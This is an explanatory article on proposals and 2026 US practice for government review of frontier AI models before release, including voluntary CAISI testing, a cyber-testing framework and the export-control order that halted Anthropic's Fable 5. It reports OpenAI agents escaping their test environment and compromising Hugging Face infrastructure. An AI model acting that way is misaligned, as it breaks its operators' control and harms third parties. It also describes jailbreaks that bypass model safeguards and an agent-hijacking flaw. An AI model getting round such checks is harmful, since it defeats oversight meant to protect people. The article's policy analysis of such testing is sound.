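# Binding government review of AI models before release: proposals, powers and trade-offs

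## What is government review before release, and what would make it binding?

In a government review before release, public officials, or testers working for them, examine an AI model before its developer offers it to outsiders. In the United States, developers of the most capable models let government testers in voluntarily, and as of early December 2026 Congress has passed no law that gives officials a dedicated power to stop a release. During 2026 several developers, most prominently Anthropic, asked Congress for such a power, along with published rules for using it, and members of both parties drafted bills.

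### The models and the tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more specifically as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they had in mind apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They acknowledged that their definition was too loose for a statute, and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as an initial way to identify such models.

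Each law or bill since then has set its own test for which models it covers. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases its test on hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.

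Proposals for review focus on three dangers: that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out or assists a serious cyberattack, or escapes the control of the people running it. A draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in autumn 2026 names the same three, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. To test for dangerous knowledge or skill, evaluators try hard to make the model do something it should not, a practice known as red-teaming. They also need to compare the result with what people could do without the model. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model raises the risk significantly above that baseline, so a model that merely repeats what is easy to find elsewhere should pass. To test for loss of control, evaluators examine other things, such as whether the model reliably does what its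 developer intends and whether it can deceive them. Anderljung and colleagues expected these tests to be harder to build.

"Release" in this debate means external deployment, or making a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, and the in-house version can be very different from the released one. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, as Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. An in-house system may also have powers that no customer's chatbot gets, such as launching training runs or changing experimental code. In-house use also tends to come before release, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that the most advanced systems will first be put to work inside the companies developing them.

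A check at release cannot prevent an accident that happens earlier, inside the laboratory. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were being tested for their hacking ability found a way out of their test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machinery. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that she would rather assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

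### Five steps of compulsion

The table below ranks five arrangements for government review by how much control over the release decision they take away from the developer.

| Step | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing, though it may let government testers in | Release goes ahead |
| Mandatory notification | Tell the government about its models, test results or accidents | Release goes ahead |
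| Mandatory testing with publication | Test the model and publish the findings | Release goes ahead |
| Stop order | Obey an order that forbids, suspends or restricts the model | Release goes ahead |
| Approval regime | Obtain permission first | No release |

The June executive order is an example of voluntary access. It invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and a developer that declines breaks no law. Companies have also signed voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models.

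President Biden's 2023 order, which required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, is the clearest American example of mandatory notification. Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* notes. Similar duties survive in state law. California's frontier AI statute, as Kwon and Casper read it in January 2026, requires companies to submit confidential risk summaries and report incidents within 15 days, but provides no independent way to verify what they submit.

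Anthropic's draft bill would go further and require developers to test their models and publish the results. With that duty alone, a developer could still release a model after a bad result, and the only consequences would be embarrassment and perhaps lost customers or a lawsuit. The draft would therefore also let the federal government block a release.

A power to block lets officials order a stop to a model that could otherwise lawfully be released. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators have worked on, which would allow orders before release. Both kinds of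 order depend on the duties above this power in the table, because officials who receive no notifications or test results have little basis for issuing one.

Medicines are the familiar example of an approval regime, and aircraft types go through something similar. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying the idea to AI, defines an approval regime as one in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, unless a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. No federal statute requires such approval for AI models.

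A stop order and an approval regime differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under a stop order, the developer can release the model unless officials notice the danger, gather evidence and act, so a short-staffed or slow agency can let a dangerous model out. Under an approval regime, the developer has to persuade officials before release, so the same agency can keep a harmless model off the market. International comparisons have begun to treat these as separate powers. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on whether high-risk or frontier systems need approval, licensing or filing, and separately on whether an authority has begun to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024.

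Deadlines can blend the two. The drug law that Congress passed in 1938 required evidence of safety before sale, but *Certified Safe* recounts that it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, so inaction favoured the manufacturer. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, has a similar structure. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for a 30-day evaluation, which the government could extend by another 30 days, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government fails to finish in time, the developer may deploy, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill therefore works like an approval regime only until the deadline. In any proposal of this kind, what happens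 after a missed deadline may matter more than whether the sponsors call it licensing.

### Codified, transparent, binding

People who want to put government review "on a proper footing" may want to codify it, make it transparent or make it binding. Codifying it means writing into law who reviews which models and when. Making it transparent means publishing the criteria, the results and the reasons for decisions. Making it binding means giving officials the power to block a model that its developer wants to release. A system can have any one of these features without the others, and there was an example of each in 2026.

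The June executive order set out a review process in a public document, but its central benchmark is classified and the framework that agencies built on it is secret. The White House declared the framework finished at the start of August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The order also does not make the review binding, since nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting (section 3(c)). It is a weak form of codification as well, because a later president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

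METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic before deployment and publishes its findings. However, the companies grant that access, and METR cannot make them act on the findings. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, called for a network of independent testers of this kind. She objected to the federal vetting that the White House was weighing in May 2026 because it would not necessarily have led to a model being blocked, and she argued that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That seems too strong as a general rule, since publication can change what customers, courts and legislators do, although it cannot stop a company that is willing to bear the criticism.

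On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The government described it as an export-control measure, so officials were claiming some existing legal power. The order had force, but no law set out a procedure for reviewing a model, and there was no published standard for Anthropic to meet. In its reply, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for force, procedure and a standard together, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

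Some government requests are hard to classify as either voluntary or binding. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". On the same day, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval in practice. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached much the same view.

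The label describes how companies behaved that June better than it describes the law. OpenAI's delay rested on voluntary agreements, and no statute would have punished a refusal. But a developer that had just seen a rival ordered to withdraw its best models had good reason to agree. Such pressure is hard to plan for, because it depends on what officials might do next and a company cannot appeal against a request. Just Security, a legal journal, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly frustrate an attempt to do so.

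### The licensing debate of 2023

The idea of requiring permission for frontier models predates these events. In July 2023 Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued for regulating such models as a class. They wrote that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and that capabilities spread quickly. They cited Meta's LLaMA as an example of this spread. Users posted its trained parameters on several websites within about a week of its announcement in February 2023.

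They proposed processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The mildest mechanism was voluntary certification. A stricter one was a supervisory authority that could investigate and fine developers, and the strictest was a government licence for wide deployment and possibly for development as well. They compared the deployment licence to the rules for medicines. Their reasons for also licensing development were that thieves might steal a model before release and that companies use models internally long before customers see them.

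The paper considered licences warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and said that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also warned that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulators without enough expertise could come under the influence of the companies they supervised, and that regulation could strengthen incumbents.

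Others were more willing to call for licences that year. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, told Congress that the country needed a licensing regime, and *Certified Safe* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as examples of public support for approval regulation. Congress did not act on these proposals. The evidence has changed since then. In 2023 the argument was about capabilities that models might acquire, but by 2026 the government had pulled two models from the market over one such capability.

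### Transparency, speed and discretion

Anyone designing a binding system has to decide how much the public gets to see, how long a review may delay a model's release, and how much officials may rely on judgment instead of fixed rules. Improving one of these usually means giving up something on another.

The open dispute in drafting the June order was over how long the government should have access to a model. An early version proposed up to 90 days, companies pushed for 14, and the final text set 30. A short window means less delay for users and the developer, but it also limits what testers can find. Toner warned that anything that has to happen before release will come under pressure to happen quickly and "could easily turn out to be rushed".

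Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that rule-writers may not have foreseen, and to act quickly because they don't have to wait for a new rule. But it also lets them reward friends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that giving the government a say in which firms get early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The James Madison Institute, which campaigns for limited government, similarly argued that when a company needs only officials' approval to start earning revenue, those officials can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

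The usual way to prevent favouritism is to publish criteria and reasons, so that outsiders can check whether officials treated similar models alike. But written reasons take time, and a full account of how a model failed a weapons test may help someone trying to build a weapon. Published rules also leave room for judgment, even when their thresholds are precise. Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, but officials would have to forecast that harm from a few weeks of tests.

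## How does voluntary review work in the United States today?

A small office in the Commerce Department does most of the US government's testing of frontier models, under agreements with individual developers. In 2026 the White House added a partly classified programme for testing models' hacking ability, and later a one-page accord in which six companies promised to supervise themselves. Developers can legally decline all three.

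### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Biden administration created the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had by then directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law permits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Most documents about the office's reviews predate the latest name and call it CAISI.

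No act of Congress established CAISI or defines its duties. The secretary of commerce gives it instructions, and a new secretary could change them without a vote in Congress. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, made CAISI the AI industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026).

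The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick in August about the lack of a permanent leader, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026).

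The centre's independence is also unclear. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and funding.

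The centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. NIST said then that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

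The figure of 40 is hard to interpret because the agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as other research, and NIST did not say how many of the 40 were of each kind. It also did not list the models or say how often a developer changed something as a result. The figure shows that the centre is active and that companies give it access, but not how much difference the reviews make.

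### One review, step by step

Under these agreements, officials can ask to review a model that worries them, but they cannot require it. The developer decides whether to consent and when the model is ready to hand over.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. NIST says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model will usually refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about whether the model could explain it. Testers need to measure that underlying capability because users may later find a way around the safeguards, or thieves may steal the model and remove them.

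The tests concentrate on national security. In June 2025 Lutnick told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. His instructions give less prominence to loss of control, although it is one of the three dangers usually named in proposals for binding review. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or software flaws that they could not share with a company's own test team.

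Specialists from other agencies may take part in the testing. They also comment regularly through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The results therefore reach several agencies as well as the developer.

The centre may publish a report but is not required to. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models were already on sale, so the reports could inform customers but came too late for public debate about whether to release them.

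A bad result has no automatic consequence. NIST describes the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements". The developer can strengthen its safeguards, restrict who gets the model, delay it or release it unchanged. To stop a release against the developer's wishes, officials have to use other powers, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

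### What the reviews have found

In the best-documented case of a review changing a product, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a browser and other software for its user. The testers combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. In about half of their attempts, they could take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

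That is a useful result for a small office. The company had little reason to resist it, because the repair was quick and the flaws threatened its own customers. CAISI had early access to the system but found the flaws after release. The case shows that voluntary testing can improve a product, but not what a developer would do if the only remedy were to delay a profitable model for months.

OpenAI's restricted first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is a weaker example of a test result's influence. It came so soon after the order against Anthropic that it is better evidence of the pressure on OpenAI.

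Much of what CAISI has published concerns Chinese models. Their developers often publish the trained parameters, so the centre can test the models without their agreement. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

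In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In his letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quotes the finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations. An evaluation like this can warn American companies against using a model, but it gives officials no power over a foreign developer that has made no agreement with them.

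By mid-2026 the publication of CAISI's findings had become a political issue. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing them. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) presents the request as a matter of American competitiveness. The letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the testing unit. Khanna made a narrower complaint in August, objecting that CAISI no longer published its results on how far Chinese models spread propaganda or censor their answers.

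The centre still issues guidance on how to test models, so the Associated Press was slightly too broad when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is draft advice on measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. Such guidance helps other testers do better work, but customers cannot use it to find out whether a particular American model passed its review.

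### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The June order created a separate route for models with advanced hacking ability. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to build it: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) points out that an earlier draft, from May, had left Commerce out of the consultation. Commerce has the most experience of testing frontier models, but the final text only requires the three departments to consult it.

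The departments had to develop the classified benchmark and threshold that the director of the NSA uses to decide which models are covered. They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could deal with the government.

The order allows three kinds of cooperation under that framework. A developer can ask during development whether a model is likely to be covered. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model. It can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

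The order's period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as coming before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and allows the full 30 days, the partners could receive it on 31 March and the public at some later date, which the order doesn't set. The total wait could therefore be well over 30 days, or shorter if the developer offers less time.

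The review is partly a safety check and partly a way to give defenders a head start, which is what early access for partners is meant to do. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital or bank repair its systems, but it can also help an attacker break into them. The order gives strengthening critical infrastructure as a reason for choosing partners. It also directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it sets up a clearinghouse where the government and companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

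Section 3 disclaims any licensing requirement and also leaves out several things a binding review would need. It does not require the government to finish its tests within the 30 days or tell the developer what it found, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer before going ahead.

Companies get few guarantees in return for sharing their models. The framework is supposed to protect their confidentiality and intellectual property and to guard against leaks by insiders. But under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from a government computer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract.

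Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the executive order an important step, Newsday reported. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but he accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. It thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

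### The cyber-testing framework of August 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the White House declared it complete on 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the announcement came a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies, but the administration still made participation voluntary for developers.

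The order is public, but the benchmark and the threshold for coverage are classified. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, which sets out how companies and agencies deal with each other, but the White House has withheld it. An official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified.

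There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly enough to escape coverage, and the questions might reveal unrepaired software flaws. These reasons apply much less to the rules on how long a review lasts or how officials choose the trusted partners. In a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked for the public standards behind such decisions and for an unclassified reply within 30 days. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, described the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI as haphazard.

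Participation is also uncertain. Forlini (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with several companies in Washington on 4 August, and that only companies that may take part would learn the details. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to the arrangement. But CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reported that the White House had not confirmed who would participate or whether anyone had agreed to submit a model. Both accounts can be true, because a company can accept a procedure in general without promising to use it for its next model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on 12 August that the White House had also not said when testing would begin.

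This is especially hard for smaller developers. A start-up planning a release may not know the threshold or how to become a trusted partner, while the three companies that commented on the draft at least know what it contained.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to government testing, did not sign.

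The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes. The company monitors its models during training and after deployment, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor, and is responsible for making sure the company acts on their findings.

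The accord covers more than the June order. It applies to models during training, when an accident inside the laboratory can already do harm, and it extends to biological and chemical dangers. But the government does not examine the models, appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Each signatory therefore hires the auditor that will judge it, and two auditors could apply quite different tests to similar models.

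The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Congress or the administration might codify parts of it later. Crowell & Moring saw it as a turn away from the June order, which had at least aimed at government scrutiny of models before release.

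Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In October the Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning carries some weight, but it does not create a legal duty to report.

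The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met the signatories. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. These deadlines make the accord easier to judge, since an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good.

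### What a developer loses by refusing

A developer that refuses government testing faces no fine or legal delay, but it gives up some practical benefits. CAISI's testers may find flaws that the company's own staff missed, as they did at OpenAI, and in classified tests they can use information that no private evaluator has. A company that stays out of the cyber programme may also not learn whether the NSA considers its model dangerous, and it loses its say in which trusted partners receive the model first.

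A company that refuses could also lose the administration's goodwill. Since the order against Anthropic, keeping that goodwill has probably been the strongest incentive to cooperate. But the incentive depends on the company's relationship with the administration in office, and a developer that expects hostile treatment anyway has less to gain from opening its models to inspection.

A developer that cooperates may lose weeks of sales while a competitor launches, and it has to trust the government with a version of its model that has no safeguards. A company in a close race, or one that expects a bad result, has the most reason to refuse, and review would be most valuable in these cases. Customers could in principle punish a company for refusing, but they may never learn that it did while the White House keeps the list of participants secret.

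## What happened when the US government stopped a model without a law made for it?

Anthropic worked with government testers before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an order under export-control law, and Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

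### The release on 9 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April the company had announced a similar model, Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave that model to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, went to partners in the same programme.

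Fable 5 was for general use, and its main protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from the dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

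*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the government knew the release was coming and did not object. But relations between the company and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations as Glasswing partners. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

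### From a phone call to an order

On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. It is uncertain whether its researchers were acting on their own initiative, since a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

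The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

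According to some accounts, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. In the Axios chronology, that deadline came with the earlier call. Anthropic let it pass and acted only when the letter came, and the letter took effect immediately. The 90-minute figure comes from Anthropic's side.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report, quotes this wording. The requirement was to last until further notice, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.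 Outsiders could therefore see which powers Lutnick claimed, though he did not explain the danger.

### How an export rule stopped a domestic service

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a California company that shows controlled designs to a visiting Canadian engineer is treated as exporting them to Canada. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

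The bureau can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without first proposing a rule or inviting public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that officials had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

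Lutnick's order treated access to the models as an export, so Anthropic needed a licence for each foreign user. An online service can usually detect a user's rough location, and Anthropic already barred use from within China, but location does not reveal nationality. With no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Anthropic could not distinguish a French student in Boston from her American roommate, and serving the French student without a licence could have brought a penalty. It therefore cut off both foreign and American users, although American citizens could still legally use Fable 5.

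The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lawyers disputed whether remote use of a model is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had long advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

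An export rule can shut down a domestic service only while the company cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information about citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. A developer with reliable records of its users' nationality could comply with the next order by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. If officials believed that a model was too dangerous for anyone to use, they would then need a different power to stop it.

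### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on X the day after the order. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's claim that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort.

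The government had a reasonable argument for treating a bypass of Fable 5 as more serious than a bypass of another model. Anthropic itself had decided that a model with these abilities was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if users could easily get around those safeguards, the risk could be large enough to justify intervention in any other technology. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach the level Mythos had set. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

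Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but said it was unclear what evidence the government had (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Without more evidence, Semafor's report adds little to the case for the order.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, disputed how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it had seen, the technique led the model to identify a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a standard of recalling models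 over a single one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

Much of this dispute was about what to measure. Officials focused on whether someone had bypassed the safeguards of an unusually dangerous model, while Anthropic focused on what that person gained from the bypass. Anthropic's measure is closer to the baseline comparison that evaluators normally use. But the government could reasonably worry that a small bypass would lead to a larger one, and it had to decide quickly whether to wait.

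Anthropic's later tests support its position on the demonstration itself. On 30 June, it reported that several less capable models found the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If accurate, that judgment is awkward for the government because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the order.

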